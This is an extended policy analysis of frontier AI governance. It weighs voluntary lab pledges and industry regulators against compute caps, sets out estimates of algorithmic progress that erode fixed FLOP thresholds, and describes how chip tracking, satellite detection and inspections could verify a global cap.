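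The plan had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has now agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

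Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, is more critical because the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* finds that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years.

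Self-regulation can begin before a dangerous model exists, and company staff will often see the warning signs first. But the pledges are voluntary, so a company could lawfully carry on after a bad audit. The pledges would be most useful if the audits gave Congress evidence for a later law.

A stronger version would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that makes rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe a July proposal of this kind from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and report that the White House was reviewing a similar one. Industry experts could update the tests quickly, and the rules would be binding. An essay in Lawfare responds to the objection that industry would capture such a body. It argues that every regulatory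 scheme runs that risk, and that a supervising agency and careful governance rules can limit it.

A Cato Institute essay raises concerns about giving one body so much power. FINRA's predecessors began with considerable freedom, but their failures led Congress to expand federal control in 1975. FINRA can put a broker out of business by expelling it, and a federal appeals court has held that FINRA probably can't use a fast-track process to expel a member before the government reviews the case. An AI equivalent that could block a model would face the same pressure for government supervision. It would need enough to satisfy the courts, and might end up as slow as the agency it was meant to replace.

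The essay instead proposes several specialised private evaluators, each under an existing agency, including one for cyber risks and another for biology. CAISI would set the capability thresholds that bring a model into the system, and a federal agency would have to make or promptly review any decision to block a model. Although the proposal comes from a libertarian think tank, it is close to licensing for the most dangerous models.

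### Which limits the opponents reject

ITIF objects to a ban on more capable AI however a government measures capability. Castro also opposes compulsory approval before release, and would rather fund CAISI's voluntary testing and strengthen computer security. This approach is reasonable for hacking, where defenders can use the same AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. It is less reassuring for engineered pathogens, because protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer than patching software.

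Cato's writers want narrow rules with strong legal safeguards, and at least one of their proposals would let the government block a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject compute as the main trigger but leave room for very strict regulation. They accept that limits on who may possess powerful models could become necessary if highly dangerous abilities spread widely, but they doubt such limits would work for long without close international coordination and warn of serious risks to personal liberty.

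## Does training compute track danger?

Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that regulators are measuring the wrong thing is most serious for a cap, because a cap has no second stage to correct its mistakes. MIRI favours a cap, and its paper *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives two conditions for one to work. Advanced models must require large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and models that developers can train below the cap must not be dangerous. The second condition holds only if training compute limits a model's capabilities for as long as the cap lasts.

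### What more compute has bought

The evidence that compute matters is strong. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from a standard formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data were, and researchers fit A, B, α and β to data. A bigger model shrinks the second term, and more text shrinks the third. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term. Each further halving would take another tenfold increase, so returns diminish but don't stop.

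Ho and colleagues fitted versions of this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They attribute 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and the rest to better methods. The most capable models have also tended to come from the largest training runs. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the news site Transformer, defends thresholds for this reason but accepts that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones.

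At any one time, training compute is a decent guide to which models are the most capable. A cap set at a fixed number of FLOP is a much worse guide to how capable a model can be, because what that amount of compute can produce changes every year.

### How fast a fixed cap decays

Ho and colleagues measured algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. They allowed each parameter and each token to count for more as the years passed, then estimated the growth rates that best explained the models' results. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so adding the two rates gives the growth in "effective compute".

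"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, which people often round to three. The paper also estimates that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with a 95% range of 3.3 to 45.7.

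If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would then need only 10²⁴ by early 2031.

Less capable models would fit under a cap sooner. Heron, the invented model that helps novices with pathogens, took 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The strictest cap anyone has proposed, 10²⁴ FLOP, would delay models like Heron by about 2.1 years unless regulators kept lowering it, because by then a developer could match Heron without exceeding the cap.

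Newer estimates vary a lot. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, account for a 2.1-fold fall each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a figure of 3.2, based on the falling price of running open models that reach a set score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That figure measures the cost of using a model, which may not fall as fast as the cost of training one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about six, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. Barnett cites estimates from three to 60.

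| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 4.7 years |
| The usual round figure | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 2025 estimate in *From AGI to ASI* | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Highest estimate Barnett cites | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues, for instance, left out everything developers do to a model after pre-training. But the uncertainty is large even within one study. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90% range for the halving time of about 2 to 22 months, which would put the hundredfold fall anywhere between 13 months and 12 years away. A legislator who writes "10²⁴ FLOP" into a treaty therefore doesn't know, even to within a factor of ten, how long that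 much compute will correspond to the same level of capability.

### Progress that needs scale

Supporters of caps may find some hope in an attempt by Gundlach and colleagues to reproduce the total gain of about 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had inferred. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. This accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total under 100-fold.

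Their explanation is that the biggest improvements help mainly at large scale. In their comparison with the LSTM, an older design, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They estimate, by extrapolation, a gain of about 350 times at the budgets of 2023. A developer with a small budget would have gained much less from the transformer.

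If this is right, a cap would slow algorithmic progress as well as training. Developers couldn't benefit from methods that help only above the cap, and might never discover them, since they can look unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about regulatory limits on compute.

I put only moderate weight on this, for three reasons. First, their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and they found so little progress at a scale of around 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP, when a cap of 10²⁴ would allow at least a hundred million times more. Second, researchers under a cap would keep whatever they had already learned from runs of 10²⁶. Third, nobody has had to work under a cap yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that capabilities could stagnate if compute stopped growing, but suggests that a long-term limit might lead researchers to make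 better and better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

### What if progress speeds up?

All the dates above assume steady algorithmic progress. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published evidence that progress may not be steady. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an eleven-week examination of Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen interviews. It concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

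The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

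METR did not measure how much compute a given capability requires, which determines how long a cap lasts. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Better methods are therefore the most likely cause, and they would have to be improving more than twice as fast as before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so if only the methods speed up, they must also make up for compute still growing at its old rate.

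If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 12.9-fold a year. Doubling the speed of progress means squaring that, to about 166-fold. If compute still grows 4.3-fold, methods must improve about 39-fold a year, which would take more than three years at their old speed. Cotra, using somewhat different assumptions, estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

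| Speed of algorithmic progress | Yearly fall in compute needed | 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁴ in |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3-fold | Early 2031 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 4.7-fold | End of 2029 |
| Twice as fast | 9-fold | Early 2029 |
| Three times as fast | 27-fold | Spring 2028 |

The later rows are possibilities, not forecasts. METR studied only one company, Anthropic, which made it withhold most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, so the models may be improving less at messier work. The figures also don't directly measure danger. A small developer trying to stay under a cap wouldn't have Anthropic's methods unless they leaked or someone else rediscovered them.

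It is also unclear how much of the acceleration would continue under a cap. A limit on the size of each training run does little to stop research, because a company with 10²⁶ FLOP available could still run a hundred experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP. Progress would slow if governments also cut the compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which research output is proportional to the square root of researchers' labour and the square root of experimental compute. In that model, a hundredfold cut in experimental compute would slow the discovery of new methods tenfold.

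### Ability that training compute misses

A developer can improve a model's performance without better pre-training methods, for example by spending more compute when the model is in use. The model can write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, or try a problem many times and pick the best attempt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces a chart from the ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, showing no plateau in performance over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But a model has to be good enough to benefit from the extra compute. The same paper expresses doubt that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute.

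Developers teach models to use that time largely through reinforcement learning on problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the move from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The estimate combines the effects of the new training and the longer answers. Ordinary algorithmic progress, at threefold a year, would take about two years to deliver the same gain.

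Distillation is another route. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a small model trained on a stronger model's answers can be nearly as capable while staying below 10²⁵ FLOP. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites 2025 research that found the price of using a model of fixed capability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Distillation is one cause, along with cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and training small models for much longer than usual, so it is hard to say how much distillation contributes by itself.

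Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, so it is better at spreading existing abilities than at creating new ones. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so distillation would be more worrying under its cap than if those teachers were unavailable. A legal model could still learn from the answers of GPT-6 Astra, which was trained with about 940 times the compute the treaty would allow.

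The cheapest route is to start from a model whose parameters are already public. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. For gpt-oss-120B, which took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1% is 5 × 10²² FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chip time would cost about $35,000. This amount of compute is also within the 10²³ FLOP of further training that MIRI's draft would permit on an older model.

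A later paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". It gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately but only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. Ho and Berg's estimate suggests a reduction closer to tenfold than a hundredfold, which is enough to undermine a cap but doesn't make compute irrelevant. However, developers can combine these routes, and each adds to the gains already made through algorithmic progress.

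### Hooker's criticism and the filter reply

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) uses several of these points to argue that compute predicts risk poorly. At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer that published a shorter version for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*. A company that trains models has an interest in how governments regulate them, but whether the argument is right depends on its premises.

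Heim and Koessler give the usual reply, that a threshold only has to pick out models worth examining. Most of the models it flags can be harmless, as long as it flags most of the dangerous ones and examining them all is cheap. This reply answers some of Hooker's premises much better than others.

**Small models often beat large ones.** Hooker notes that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon-180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. The gap in compute is smaller, because Meta trained its model on far more text. By the 6ND estimate, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of Falcon-180B's 3.8 × 10²⁴. Hooker also reports that the best daily scores for models under 13 billion parameters on one public leaderboard rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. A compute threshold can still be a useful filter if the abilities that worry regulators appear first in the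 largest models, as Transformer argues, but it would miss smaller models that acquire those abilities later.

**Nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale.** Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, Hooker finds no scientific justification for the thresholds in use. The reply that thresholds are only a filter for choosing which models to examine is strongest against this objection, because the examination is meant to find what nobody could predict. The threshold only needs to be low enough to include the models regulators are unsure about.

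**Two models trained with the same amount of compute can pose different risks.** One may have had thorough safety training and the other none. A compute threshold used as a filter sends both to examiners, who can tell them apart.

**The rules don't say clearly what to count.** Hooker points out that a developer could avoid the US order's lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological data below half of the total. It was also unclear how to treat a system that combines several models, none of them large. Treating the threshold as only a first filter doesn't solve this, because a company that can use the definitions to avoid the filter is never examined. Better drafting can help, and the EU and California now count training after pre-training.

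**Thresholds direct attention away from models already in use.** Released models have now passed the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so Hooker's claim that it addressed only future risks, which was fair in 2024, is out of date.

Hooker makes a good case that compute is a poor measure of risk, but a weaker case that governments shouldn't use it to decide which models to examine.

### Why a ban needs more from the number

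Suppose 50 models cross a threshold and five of them are dangerous. If each model that crosses it must undergo $1 million of testing, the 45 false alarms cost $45 million, which is small compared with what the industry spends. If crossing it makes a model illegal, the public loses 45 harmless models. The threshold is equally inaccurate in both cases, but only the testing rule provides a way to correct the mistakes.

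Falcon-180B and Llama-3 8B show the same problem with real models. A filter at 10²⁵ FLOP would have flagged neither, which is reasonable. But a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have outlawed Falcon-180B and allowed Llama-3 8B, the better model.

A ban also gives developers a much stronger reason than a reporting rule does to weaken the link between compute and capability. Nobody could legally sell a new model that exceeded the cap, so the industry's most profitable research would be finding ways to get more capability out of 10²⁴ FLOP. Hooker invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and it applies most strongly to a ban.

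A strict cap can partly make up for compute being an inaccurate measure of danger. If the limit is so low that no model near it is dangerous, there is no need to sort dangerous models from safe ones. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a developer would need about 6.2 years to fit a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3.1 years if progress were twice as fast. Such a low cap also bans far more harmless models, which its supporters accept because they think allowing a single dangerous one could be fatal.

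A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, as in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan, has no such margin. Any improvement in methods would let developers surpass today's best models while staying under the cap. Both plans therefore have to rely heavily on the other limits they include.

### Can regulators repair the measure?

Barnett accepts that governments would have to keep lowering the cap, but they would need to know how fast to lower it. If a regulator cut the cap threefold each year while methods improved sixfold, then after four years developers could legally train models with capabilities that would originally have required 16 times the initial cap. If it cut the cap sixfold each year while methods improved only threefold, the cap would be 16 times stricter than intended after the same period.

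Hooker's alternative is a threshold that adjusts to cover a set share of each year's models. This could work as a filter, but as a ban it would tighten automatically, whether or not anything dangerous was happening. If the law prohibited any model larger than 90% of last year's models, all of next year's models would fall under that limit, and the following limit would be lower.

Some kinds of compute are easier to add to the total than others. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning are fairly simple to count because they take place on the developer's own machines. When a developer distils a model, Aguirre would also count the compute used to train the teacher model. That works if the developer owns the teacher, but it is much harder if the training data includes answers that thousands of people got from someone else's model and posted online.

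Counting inference compute would not help a threshold track danger. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Even if a user used 10,000 times as much compute on one hard problem, that would add less than 1/400,000 of the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used in training. Adding up inference across all users would only measure the model's popularity. If 100 million people each asked for one 10,000-token answer a day, inference compute would overtake training compute in 45 days.

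*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* objects that a threshold including inference would depend on both the model and how people use it. It tentatively suggests keeping 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training and adding a smaller threshold for some other systems. If the smaller threshold covered models trained to reason at length, regulators wouldn't have to count inference. It would be 10²⁵ FLOP at Ho and Berg's exchange rate. This is a sensible fix, but the threshold would need revising whenever the exchange rate changed.

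Adding capability tests to compute thresholds is the most promising fix, because tests can catch a small model that is dangerous and clear a large one that isn't. Hooker would similarly replace compute alone with an index that combines several measures. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Tests also need a finished model, so a government that wants to base its decision on test results has to let developers train first, which gives it a licensing system instead of a compute cap.

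## Can a global cap be verified and enforced?

Governments can enforce a compute cap before a dangerous model exists, but only if inspectors know where the world's AI chips are and what they are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. A violator needs only one large enough cluster, so failure at any of these tasks can defeat the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first, as dangerous models require less compute.

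### Watching declared chips

In the system they consider sufficient, every AI chip sits in a declared facility where inspectors have constant access and tamper-proof cameras cover the machines. Instruments outside the chips record power use and network traffic, because training usually looks different from everyday use. During a large training run, thousands of chips work at a steady high load and constantly exchange parameter updates. When a company serves customers, the load follows demand, and small groups of chips can work separately.

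According to Ansari, software that reads such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. If violations are rare, however, most of the jobs it flags could be legal. For example, if a facility ran 1,000 jobs, 10 of them illegal, and the software misclassified 5% of legal jobs and 5% of illegal ones, it would flag nine or ten illegal jobs and about 50 legal ones. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

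Inspectors therefore need a way to check a particular job in detail. Much of the research on this goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. Ansari describes a scheme that works roughly like this:

1. Built-in software on each chip saves a snapshot of the model's parameters from time to time and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the snapshot. The software stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
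2. Inspectors examine the logs of a sample of chips. The developer has to explain them with a training transcript, a record of how it trained the model.
3. Inspectors repeat short stretches of the training, starting from one snapshot, and check that they arrive at the next.

A developer can't invent an innocent history afterwards, because it would have to match the hashes already on record. Inspectors also need to check only a sample of the chips. If a secret run used 1% of a company's chips, the chance that none of n randomly chosen chips was used in it is 0.99ⁿ. A sample of 300 chips would include at least one from the secret run about 95% of the time, whether the company owned 30,000 chips or 3 million. This assumes that the logs are accurate and that the inspectors know about all the chips.

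Secrecy makes verification difficult, since no company wants to show its parameters to a rival country's inspectors. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a training transcript is genuine without revealing anything else, but Shavit found that such proofs would take far too much computation. He suggested instead repeating the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, and left the design of a provably secure and efficient protocol to future work.

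A simpler rule would let declared chips run existing models but not train new ones. Scher and colleagues would begin their monitoring with this distinction. It is difficult to verify because even a small amount of unexplained computation or communication could hide some training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests tests that would be good enough, such as accounting for more than 95% of a chip's computation or wiping its memory every few minutes. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

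Governments could avoid most of these technical problems by relying on human inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the US and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, code and records of computing jobs, and could question employees. This access goes well beyond the audits of compute shares that some pacing plans require, and it could reveal banned research that a chip's logs might not.

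The drawback of open access is that each country would learn the other's best methods. AI Frontiers replies that spies can steal them anyway. That is partly true, but stealing them takes effort, and open access would reveal them all at once. It could even help a secret project, because a government that learned more efficient methods from its rival would need fewer hidden chips.

If inspectors still can't tell what a facility is doing, they can have its power cut off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect monitoring of declared chips to keep working as the cap falls. A lower cap gives inspectors more facilities to watch, which costs more, but it doesn't make any one chip harder to watch.

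### Following new chips from the factory

AI chips are easier to track than most goods because so few companies can make them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants made processors even close to the leading edge as of 2023.

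Inspectors at those plants could record each chip as it was made and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared facility. Governments would refuse almost all transfers outside the system and halt production at any plant that inspectors couldn't track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough today, since nobody could secretly build a plant that could make frontier chips. As training methods improve, less advanced chips will suffice, so secret plants will become more practical. But a chip plant would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

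After installation, inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies to a server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a coded question and gets the right answer in 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back. The chip must therefore be within 1,500 km of Singapore, so it can't be in mainland China. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

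Checking a chip's location this way is cheap, but a chip that is switched off or still in its box can't respond, so inspectors would also have to count hardware by hand. The reply shows where the chip is, but not who is using it or for what.

Tracking new chips also doesn't cover the millions that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that these would still matter even if new chips soon made up most of the world's supply, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s is just as capable in a world with 100 million other chips.

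### Finding hidden sites

Public sources show how difficult this search would be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located facilities holding 15% of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, using permits, company documents and satellite images, so a government could find many more. It has also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

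Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. Nobody is likely to have that many in one secret place, but ownership records alone can't rule it out.

An inspector can't tell who is using the chips just from knowing who owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. The inspector would also need the owner's rental records.

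Satellite images can reveal a large data centre mainly because of its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and releases nearly all of it as heat, so it needs a row of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. The computers fit in about 2,000 square metres, and this much cooling is unusual on such a small building. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

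The table shows what happens as a site gets smaller. The last column assumes 40% utilisation and a run of nine months.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant, which is difficult to conceal | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
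| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 9 × 10²³ FLOP |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes mostly from a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, though intelligence agencies may do better. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten admit that they rely on this single analysis.

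Electricity records are similarly poor at identifying small data centres. One 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as the smallest of these.

Human sources might fill some of the gap. Somebody has to buy the chips, install them and run the training, and any of those people could report a violation. Rocco, in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, describes an American bill that would pay and protect people who report breaches of chip export controls. A treaty could offer similar rewards. But a small site needs few staff, and a state determined to keep a secret can threaten them.

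All these limits apply only if the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

### Applying the limits to two caps

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan both propose a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. To exceed it in nine months, a violator would need a little over 100,000 H100s. Satellite analysts can reliably find clusters about a tenth that size, so the cap looks enforceable today.

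There is less room for error than this suggests. The nine-month limit on useful runs assumes rapid progress in chips and methods. Progress would be much slower under a worldwide halt, so a violator could spread a run over three years using about 26,000 H100s, a number that a state might be able to hide. The violator might also split the run among several smaller sites. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, linked at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are tiny compared with frontier models, but the method is improving.

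*A Narrow Path* partly deals with this through its separate speed limit, which bans clusters faster than about 10,000 H100s. That is almost exactly the size at which satellite detection starts to fail. Inspectors could treat any undeclared site above that size as a violation, without having to work out what it had been computing.

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below the detection limit from the start. A little over 100 H100s could reach it in nine months, and they would fit in a shipping container. Scher and colleagues' proposal would therefore have to rely on factory records, informants and inspections of suspicious buildings, and some small violations would probably still go unnoticed.

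But a small violation of a low cap isn't necessarily dangerous. A model secretly trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would probably be weaker than many of the models that Scher and colleagues would leave in use. Matching GPT-6 Astra with today's methods would still take about 100,000 H100s, which are no easier to hide under a stricter limit. The low cap gives inspectors a margin, since the violations they would miss are much smaller than the ones they most need to catch.

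Better training methods would use up that margin. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the equivalent of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run today could be done at a site with 10,000 H100s after a little over two years, and in a container after a little over six. This applies under either cap. If an agreement did not restrict research, satellites would therefore stop being a dependable way to find the most dangerous secret projects after about two years.

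### Which tools were ready by late 2026

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed. Governments can already inspect buildings, read electricity meters and demand records from cloud companies, but nobody has a working system that counts the FLOP on each chip and resists tampering by the chip's owner. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record this kind of information, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the owner can access them.

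Some tools have since moved from proposals to trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot, on a rack of Nvidia H200s, that records network traffic and repeats declared work to see whether the results match. A start-up called Lucid Computing is testing verification tools on H100 servers while a government-funded team, which controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, tries to defeat them. Amodo builds these systems, so it has an interest in presenting them as promising, and a single rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

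Location checks are closer to use. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require American exporters to have a way to verify where their advanced chips are. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls Nvidia's staff telling him that of course they could track chips, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

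The Chip Security Act is looser than its supporters sometimes imply. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes a March version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method. One option is "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for if it knew the date. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* adds that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch. The bill would help governments track chips but wouldn't give them the remote control that some treaty proposals assume.

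| Tool | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection, electricity records, cloud companies' records | In use for other purposes |
| Software that recognises training from power and network data | Works when operators cooperate, unproven against cheating |
| Location checks by signal timing | Demonstrated on H100s |
| Repeating declared work to check it | Small pilots |
| Shavit's full scheme for checking training transcripts | Proposed, with no provably secure protocol |
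| Tamper-resistant FLOP counters and off-switches on chips | Designs only |
| Chips that train only with several governments' digital signatures | Concept only |

Ansari cites an estimate that the on-chip tools would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip companies started now, the tools would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Satellites may become unreliable well before then, so any agreement in the next few years would depend mainly on inspectors and factory records.

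Governance hardware may not need perfect security. Ansari suggests that it should be tamper-evident, like the seals that nuclear inspectors put on equipment. A state can break a seal, but it can't easily hide that from the inspectors.

### What chip smuggling says about export controls

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether governments can control where chips go. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee the opposite: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

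Smugglers seem to move large quantities of chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024. That is less than 1% of the 20.2 million chips in the later worldwide count. But their price, $36,000 to $50,000 each, suggests they were about H100 class. A single cluster of 140,000 H100s could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven months. So even if controls prevent the diversion of more than 99% of the world's chips, the rest can be enough to exceed the highest cap anyone has proposed.

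A chip seller may know little about its customers, as Nvidia's experience with Megaspeed shows. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang testified that chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. He said that when Nvidia tried to check Megaspeed's shipments, it got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed, but Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that the company kept receiving the chips.

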